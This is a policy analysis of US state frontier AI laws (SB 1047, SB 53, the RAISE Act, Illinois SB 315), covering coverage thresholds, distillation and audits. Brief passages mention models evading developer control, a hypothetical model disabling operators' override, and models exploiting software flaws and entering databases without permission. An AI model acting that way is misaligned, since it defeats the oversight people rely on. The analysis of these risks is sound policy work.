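It is less clear how dangerous they are. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, and the finished model did badly on them. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also pick out variants of the virus behind Covid-19 that evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance. The experiment shows that a third party can undo the filtering cheaply, but not that the resulting model would be much help to someone trying to build a pathogen.

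Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied a later step, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check for dangerous requests. The researchers used AI design tools to change the sequences of known toxins while keeping their predicted shapes, and many of the rewritten versions got past the software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In this case, the most useful fix was at the company that makes the DNA, the kind of physical control that Lofgren and Eshoo had wanted.

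Both studies suggest that specialised models mostly help people who already know what to do with a sequence. A general chatbot can explain laboratory work to a beginner, but a protein model cannot. This is a reason to put the larger models first, but hardly a reason to ignore the specialised ones, because a skilled group is the most likely to succeed. Restoring a threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered few developers, and a duty to test a model and publish the results would not have been much of a burden for them. Some developers of such models are academic laboratories and non-profit institutes, but a revenue test like SB 53's would exempt most of them from that law's heavier duties.

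### What a line at 10^26 finds and misses

A compute threshold is good at identifying whichever general model first reaches a dangerous ability, because the companies that get there first tend to have both the newest methods and the most compute. Efficiency gains do not usually let a small developer overtake them. The threshold can also be applied during training and before release. Newsom's claim that smaller models might be just as dangerous is weakest for general models of the same year, among which a very large difference in size is still a good guide to which ones need watching.

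The compute threshold misses later models that match the ability of those above it with a fraction of the training compute. A developer can build one by using better methods, copying a stronger model or using a lot of compute at inference, perhaps within months and almost certainly within a few years. The threshold also misses specialised biology models, whatever they can do.

The value of a delay before downloadable models catch up with leading ones depends on what people do in that time. If a leading model learns to find flaws in common software, defenders can use it to find and fix many of them in 6 or 7 months. Vaccines take much longer to test, make and distribute than software updates, so the same gap in the law is more dangerous for pathogens than for cyberattacks.

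The interval is also useful only to people who know what the leading models can do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a follow-up to the California Report by a group that includes the report's lead writer, Singer, notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. It defends SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but still counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make in implementing the law.

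## SB 53: compute for the model, revenue for the company

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, keeps SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations. It drops the requirement that the computation cost over $100 million and uses the company's revenue instead. In the text that ETO reproduces, coverage depends on how the law defines "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer."

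SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. SB 53 therefore does not cover a very expensive weather-forecasting model, though SB 1047 would have. It probably also excludes a model trained only on protein sequences, however much computation the training used.

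The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model pretrained with 7 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model once reinforcement learning adds another 4 × 10^25. The text does not mention failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which counts under the EU's rules.

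SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that starts a run intending to pass 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. The model's status is less clear, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Partway through the run, at 6 × 10^25, the company may be a frontier developer without a frontier model. Developers test unfinished models, so this could matter if one did damage.

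A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

### What each tier must do

| Rule | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
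| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
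| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic report is short and gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. The heaviest duty is the frontier AI framework, a document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

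As the last row of the table shows, SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid a critical safety incident would break the law without risking its fine. The attorney general might be able to sue under California's unfair competition statute, which covers business practices that break other laws, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue on their own. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers. That is wrong, because the duty also covers smaller frontier developers, but they have less to fear from not reporting.

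### Four invented developers

Alder is a startup that has raised $900 million, trained a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $40 million last year. Investors' money does not count as revenue, so Alder is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic report and report critical safety incidents. It needs no framework, even if its own tests show that the model could help someone build a weapon. It does not have to disclose that result, though it may not lie about it.

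If Alder has gross revenue of $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The law has no grace period, so Alder would need a framework that day. If its revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would lose that status on 1 January 2029, even with the same model still on sale. The law does not define gross revenue or limit it to sales in California. It also does not require a developer to do business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz had complained of the same gap in SB 1047.

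Birch, a software company with $40 billion in revenue, has no duties under SB 53 because it trained its general model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute line. Its safety staff also lack the new whistleblower protections, which cover only employees of frontier developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins give DeepSeek as a real example of a developer below the line. Its latest models in October 2025 would not have counted as frontier models, although a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

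Birch could also choose to stay where it is. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where duties begin so suddenly that companies have a reason to stay below it. I doubt the jump in duties is large enough to matter much. Most leading developers published safety frameworks before the law, and a company that held back a better model to avoid publishing one would lose far more to its competitors than it saved.

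Cedar downloads an open model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the 10^26 line, and Cedar used only a fifth of that amount. If only Cedar's own compute counts, the model has no frontier developer and nobody owes any duties for it.

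If the original company's compute counts as well, Cedar is a frontier developer. But so is a student who spends $500 fine-tuning an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is also above the threshold. A court would probably look for a way to exclude the student, for instance by counting only people whose added training pushes a model over the threshold, but the text contains no such distinction. SB 1047 had dealt with the problem, though crudely, by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

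Before the final vote, industry groups asked that the bill state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The enacted law does not include this statement. It requires a framework for the developer's own frontier models, but leaves open whether a copy altered by an unaffiliated party still counts as one of them.

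Dogwood, a hypothetical laboratory with 60 staff and $5 million in revenue, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its parent company sells $80 billion of household goods a year. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controller with it, so Dogwood is a large frontier developer. Without this rule, any company could avoid the framework requirement by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

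The law does not define "control". A parent that owns all of Dogwood clearly controls it, but it is unclear whether a technology company controls a startup if it owns 30% of it, holds a board seat and supplies all its chips. If an investment fund held majority stakes in both Alder and a supermarket chain, Alder would probably count as large, because the two companies would be under common control. That seems odd, since the supermarket's sales do not pay for Alder's safety team.

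SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a "third party", but does not settle whether a sister company is one. If it is not, Dogwood could give its model to a sister company that has trained no models, and so is not a frontier developer, and the sister company could sell access to the public. A court would have good reason to disregard this arrangement because SB 53 calls for liberal construction, but the act lacks SB 1047's express rule against companies that structured themselves to avoid liability.

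### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk," a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will contribute materially to harm above a set size by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list.

| | SB 1047: critical harm | SB 53: catastrophic risk |
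|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Property | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
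| Crimes by the model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Other | Harms of comparable severity | Evading the control of the developer or user |

SB 53 sets the casualty threshold at 50 people, where SB 1047 left the number to the courts. It also doubles the property threshold to $1 billion, so the payments company whose model took $600 million from its customers would no longer qualify, even though SB 53 lists theft. SB 53 is broader on weapons, because the property threshold applies to them too. A radiological device that shut a port without killing anyone would count if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

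SB 53's wording on cyberattacks leaves out the case that most worried SB 1047's supporters. Suppose a hacker uses a frontier model to write every line of an attack on a power grid, reads and approves each step, and causes $5 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have covered the attack because the model supplied precise instructions. SB 53's cyberattack clause does not cover it because a human supervised the model throughout, and neither of the other two clauses applies. The attack would count if the hacker had told the model to bring down the grid and left it unsupervised. An earlier draft had included models that "assist in a cyberattack".

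The list of crimes also omits manslaughter, so it might not cover a model that ran a chemical plant recklessly and killed 60 people. The third kind of conduct, evading control, partly fills this gap because it doesn't have to involve a crime. If the model had also disabled the operators' override, the deaths would probably count.

"Single incident" is narrower than the July 2025 wording, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A model that stole $10 million from each of 150 companies over a year would take $1.5 billion in what is plainly a scheme but may count as 150 separate incidents.

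Some of the exclusions are new. Falls in share prices do not count as property loss, and SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which is close to an exclusion Anthropic had wanted in 2024. The exclusion for public information, already narrower than SB 1047's, does not apply when the other source is itself a foundation model. Under SB 1047, a developer could have defended itself by pointing to a smaller, publicly available AI model that gave the same dangerous answer.

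### Capability thresholds that companies write themselves

SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 does not bar release, and its capability trigger is part of the frontier AI framework that each large developer must write. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it acts on the results. The developer must comply with the framework it writes.

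Suppose a company's framework includes a test in which biology students attempt part of a dangerous laboratory procedure. If students using the model succeed more than twice as often as students using only a search engine, the company will not release it without extra safeguards. With a new model, students succeed 2.6 times as often. If the company releases that model without extra safeguards, it has broken the law, even though the test comes from its own framework rather than a statute.

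The company can also raise the threshold from two to three and release the model the next day. The law gives it 30 days to publish the changed framework and a justification. Its report on the new model must summarise the risk assessment and the results, so outsiders could eventually compare the two documents. But the law does not require the justification to be good, or to appear before the release.

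The scheme also rewards vague drafting, because a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is much harder to breach than a promise to stop at a stated score. The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standard for these documents. The $1 million fine adds little pressure, since it equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier and less than half an hour of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year.

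Supporters saw this flexibility as the main attraction. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and made an obligation of what leading companies already did voluntarily. Without such a requirement, it argued, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. The obligation helps because a voluntary commitment is easiest to abandon when it becomes expensive. The law makes abandoning a commitment public, but it does much less about a company whose commitments were weak to start with.

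*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and should let agencies set and enforce standards.

### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In early July, Wiener expanded it to cover any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's revenue. The duties applied to all of that company's foundation models, including small ones, unless its protocol explained why some posed no material catastrophic risk.

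The Assembly committee then made the bill stricter in some ways and narrower in others. Its July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the changes. The committee added the capability thresholds. It pointed to Google, which had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and to OpenAI, which had written that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Such statements give outsiders more information than a description of test procedures does, and outsiders can rerun a test against a published threshold. The committee also wanted developers to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed a threshold, but the final law does not include that duty.

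The committee also added yearly independent audits, starting only in 2030 to give a market for AI auditors time to develop. It added a revenue test of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal. The committee justified the test by quoting the California Report's doubts about relying on compute alone. But Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned in the same chapter against judging AI developers by company size.

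The amendments of 5 September, which the committee described as a response to opponents' concerns, went mostly the other way:

- The revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million, and frontier developers below it received the lighter set of duties.
- Models below the compute line dropped out, even those of the largest companies.
- The casualty line fell from 100 people to 50.
- The audits disappeared.
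- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Assessments of risk from internal use, which companies would have had to publish, became confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers.

Only the casualty threshold clearly made the law broader. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

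The removal of smaller models has had less attention than the audits but may matter as much. A large developer can distil its best model into a much smaller one and release the weights. The July version of the bill would have required the developer to assess that model or explain why it was harmless. The final law requires the framework to cover only frontier models. The whistleblower chapter still uses the older, wider definitions, so the law protects an employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from a small model, even though the company has no duty to assess that model.

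### Who may redefine the frontier

The July text would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides. The department's mandate covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not the definition of catastrophic risk or the list of reportable incidents.

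The law directs the department to aim for definitions that cover models "at the frontier" and well-resourced companies, and to align with any federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. This suggests that the compute threshold should rise as leading models use more compute. The law firm Orrick reads the process the same way. Its *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the yearly review as the remedy for "scope creep", in which more and more models cross a fixed threshold.

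In its September analysis, the committee also raised the opposite problem, that better training methods may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. It suggested that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities. The Reason Foundation, which otherwise praises the law's narrow scope, criticizes the fixed compute threshold on similar grounds. The department can recommend lowering the threshold for that reason only if it treats a model well behind the leaders as being at the frontier, which the statute's wording makes difficult.

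ARI also criticises the process as too slow for a federal law, while noting that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. The concern is fair, since Congress has no comparable record on AI. Even in California, a January recommendation would normally take effect only after a bill passed both houses and was signed, and the leading models could have grown severalfold by then.

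### Newsom's objections a year later

Newsom objected in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does not resolve this objection. It keeps the same compute threshold, leaves out specialised models, and exempts small companies with large models from the heavier duties. Its only concession is a finding that smaller models may need further legislation.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They wrongly claimed that it covered only companies above the revenue threshold, but those companies did bear nearly all of its obligations. A company that can pay more than $100 million for a 10^26-operation training run can also pay a few people to write a framework, so the usual defence of a revenue test, that startups cannot afford compliance staff, is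 weak at current prices. That defence will get stronger as computing prices fall.

Newsom's objection about deployment context had almost no effect on the trigger in SB 53. A developer must list a model's intended uses, and its framework must cover the decision to deploy, but its duties are the same whether a hospital or a shop uses the model. Newsom could accept this because the duties are lighter than those in SB 1047, and publishing a framework does not burden "basic functions" much. This leaves open whether he was right about the trigger. SB 53 also falls short of another demand in the veto message, that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Its maximum fine is a tenth of the penalty that SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

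Of his demands, SB 53 best meets the one for evidence, though indirectly, since the law is meant to produce evidence rather than rest on it. The November 2026 Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote presents this as a reasonable approach because acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks.

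The weak part of that plan is verification. Without audits, the state depends on whistleblowers, companies' own summaries, and the threat of a fine for misleading statements. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's policy for years. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's, so a mistake in the coverage rule could spread. Several of the Carnegie report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in that rule, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

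Newsom's administration has meanwhile moved away from letting companies set their own thresholds. In 2026 he signed laws to create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. Audits had been delayed until 2030 because there was no market of such auditors. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The announcement describes these as standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would include Alder, Birch and Cedar, and would require neither a compute threshold nor a revenue test.

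## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act had its own rule for which models to cover, including a clause that covered small models that copy the abilities of large ones. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The new version drops that clause and uses California's definitions. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in the summer of 2026 and added independent audits.

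### The act as passed

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of the following:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model that someone had produced by distilling a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million

The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. Accredited universities were exempt when they did academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took over the duties.

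A spending test covers different companies than SB 53's revenue test. Alder, the invented startup with $40 million in revenue, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which at $2 per chip-hour cost about $417 million. New York would have given Alder every duty in the act, while California requires little more than a basic report and incident reports. A student who fine-tuned a huge open model for $500 would have had no duties under the spending test, because the student had not spent $100 million. And since past spending never goes down, a company could not have left the top tier after a bad year, as it can under SB 53.

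The act counted only the computation in a model's "final training run", which left out failed runs and experiments. Developers now often train in stages, and the wording did not make clear whether every stage was part of the final run. If a company spent $90 million on pretraining and $60 million on reinforcement learning, the combined $150 million would buy about 1.08 × 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour, just above the compute threshold. The model would have met the cost test if both stages counted, but not if only the reinforcement learning did.

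### Harm, release and reporting

Large developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. As in SB 1047, any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted. A model that recklessly ran a chemical plant and killed 120 people would have qualified. SB 53 has a shorter list of crimes, which leaves out manslaughter.

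The act had no separate category for cyberattacks. An attack by an unsupervised model would have counted as a crime. If a hacker used a model to write an attack on a power grid and approved each step, the attack would have been outside the definition, as under SB 53.

A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The ban would therefore have covered an unreleased model used to write the company's software, as well as a model on sale.

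A clause about human wrongdoers made this bar weaker than it looks. When a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted against the developer only if three conditions were met: the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm, and the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and thinks there is a one-in-500 chance that someone will use them in a nerve agent attack that kills thousands. Most people would call that an unreasonable risk, but the company's lawyers could argue that a one-in-500 event is not a probable consequence. Under an earlier text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced that March, it was enough that the developer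 made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

Developers had to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Even if nobody had been hurt, theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model doing things on its own that no user had requested all counted if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

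### The distillation clause

New York's clause made coverage depend partly on where a model's abilities came from, which an ordinary compute threshold does not reflect. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-eighth of the main threshold and well below the EU's 10^25. Of the bills the three legislatures passed, only New York's had a provision aimed at small but capable models.

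New York's coverage of distilled models would have mattered most for open weights. Suppose a company spends $400 million training a model, distils it into a much smaller one for $8 million, and publishes the small model for anyone to download. Users can remove its safeguards and run it cheaply. Under SB 53, the company's framework has to cover only the large model. In New York, the company would have had to apply its safety protocol to the small model too, and could not have released it if doing so created an unreasonable risk.

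The clause did much less about small companies. A startup that spent $8 million distilling another company's frontier model would have trained a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have had no duties until it had spent $100 million, which would have taken 13 such models. The clause mostly extended the responsibilities of companies that were already covered to more models. This addresses part of Newsom's complaint about small models and spares the small firms that SB 1047's opponents wanted to protect, but it leaves a dangerous copy unregulated when a small firm makes it.

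The definition of distillation had gaps too. It covered only "supervised" techniques, in which a model learns from examples of correct output. If a large model graded a small one's attempts during reinforcement learning, the small model might not have counted as distilled. The small model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A copy that kept the large model's knowledge of chemistry but lost its ability to write poetry or code might have failed that test, even though the chemistry was the reason to worry about it. The clause applied only to copies of models above the main threshold, so it did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model.

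In the March version, a distilled model could count as a frontier model however little it cost. The $5 million floor was in the definition of a large developer, and any company with a $100 million model had already passed it. The legislature then moved the floor into the definition of a frontier model, which exempted a large company's cheaper copies, such as one distilled for $2 million. The floor was a fixed dollar amount, so falling computing prices would have exempted larger copies each year. At $1 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

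A company might also have trained its large model in one subsidiary and distilled it in another that had spent very little. The March version had a rule against such arrangements, but the legislature dropped it before passage. The final definition of a "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert", which a court could have used to treat the two subsidiaries as one developer.

None of this would have covered a small model that a developer trained from scratch with better methods, or a specialised biology model. The clause dealt with one way a model can be more dangerous than its compute would lead one to expect. Copying is probably the easiest of these ways to write into law, because the developer knows which model it copied, at least when that model was its own.

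### Signing a bill in order to change it

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. A governor who wants changes often negotiates them with the legislature's leaders and signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature then passes a second bill with the agreed changes early the next year. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. In the meantime, the original version is law, though both sides have agreed to replace it.

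Hochul said she changed the RAISE Act to match California. She negotiated the $500 million revenue test to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as the National Law Review reported. California's SB 53 had become law in September, and companies were already preparing to comply with it. A shared rule may also have seemed easier to defend against the federal government. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

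New York could have matched the revenue test and kept the distillation clause. In the National Law Review's account of the deal, distilled models were still covered, and revenue determined which companies had to comply. That combination would have worked quite well, because a company with $20 billion in revenue would have had duties for the small models it distilled, while startups would have had none.

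The replacement text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), went further by repealing the whole article and adopting California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on 6 January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It removed the distillation clause, the cost test, the bar on release and the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions, and it lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also adopted California's narrower list of reportable incidents, which includes the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

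The case for a single definition is that a company's lawyers and engineers can decide once which of its models are covered. The saving is real but modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Large developers sell the same models nationwide, so they could have met a broader New York rule by following it everywhere.

### What New York kept and added

New York's version still differs from SB 53 in several ways:

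- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, runs the scheme and can write rules.
- A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years.
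- Large frontier developers share the cost of running the scheme.
- The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
- Universities in the state remain exempt for academic research, and so does Empire AI, a public research computing consortium.

The reporting deadline may matter less than it seems, because the narrower definition leaves fewer incidents to report. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

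The new office can require companies to report or publish more, including information about what happened after an incident. The act does not expressly let the office change who is covered. The office can recommend amendments in a yearly report, starting in January 2028, but the legislature would have to pass them. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the office could probably do no more about its developer than California's Department of Technology could.

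The filing requirement makes it harder for a company to decide quietly that the law doesn't cover it, because the office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. If a company with a very large model is missing, journalists and competitors can ask why. Embarrassment would probably be a stronger reason to file than the fine, which is only $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the tier.

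A private company's statement must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. This gives the office ownership information that California's regulators may lack. New York, like California, adds up the revenue of companies under common control without defining control. The ownership records would at least show which investors might have control.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act includes no protection for whistleblowers. Gounardes's March 2025 bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a substantial risk of critical harm, but neither the act as passed nor its replacement does so. The act also provides for no audits, so the office will depend mostly on what companies choose to tell it. Members of the public can report incidents, but few outsiders would know about one inside a company.

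The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois requires an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold for coverage as California's law and places most duties on developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only the disclosure and whistleblower rules start then. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

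The main addition is an annual audit. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks. The auditor must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer then has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a "high-level summary", and neither party may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants.

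Under SB 53, if a company releases a model that failed a test in its own framework, the state has to rely on the company's summary or a whistleblower to find out. An Illinois auditor could compare the test records with the framework and report the breach, but might find nothing wrong if the company had relaxed the test first. The audit checks whether a company follows its framework, so a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

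New York nearly adopted this rule first. The March 2025 version of the RAISE Act required yearly audits, in which the auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls and signed a certificate. Companies would have had to publish the auditor's report with redactions. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the act. Outsiders will learn less from Illinois's published summary than they would have from that report, because the company can omit any detail it considers too fine.

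| Law | Models covered | Lower threshold for models built from others | Companies with the main duties | Limit on release | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for over $10 million | Any private developer of a covered model | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly from 2026 |
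| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Distilled for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| SB 53 | General-purpose, over 10^26 operations | None | Over $500 million in revenue | The developer's own framework | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | General-purpose, over 10^26 operations | None | Over $500 million in revenue | The developer's own framework | None |
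| SB 315 | General-purpose, over 10^26 operations | None | Over $500 million in revenue | The developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and sees them as a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the Illinois law as another piece in a patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the laws cover almost exactly the same developers but differ on deadlines, filings and audits.

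Illinois added an audit requirement without changing the coverage rule. Dougherty (2026) reported at the signing that Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US market for AI. No leading company is likely to withdraw from Illinois to avoid an audit. The audit also examines the framework the company uses everywhere, so people in other states get some of the benefit. New York could have done the same with its distillation clause.

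### Federal efforts to override the state laws

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only a statute from Congress, a regulation that a statute authorises, or the Constitution itself can override one. The Trump administration has therefore relied on lawsuits, federal funding and proposals to Congress.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal efforts to override state AI laws. Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, gave a Justice Department task force the sole job of fighting state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement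 arguing that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

States kept legislating anyway, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. The only suits in Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account are those that xAI and the Justice Department brought over Colorado's original AI Act, with none against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

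The administration went to court over Colorado's original act, which had a use trigger, the kind Newsom had seemed to prefer. One likely reason is that the act told many ordinary businesses how to make decisions, while the frontier laws mainly require a few companies to publish documents that most of them already published. Challengers could still argue that the frontier laws compel speech or burden trade between states. Because New York and Illinois copied California, those arguments would apply equally to all three laws, and a single ruling might endanger them all.

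Congress is the more serious threat to these laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections and independent verification among its contents. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees that day (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

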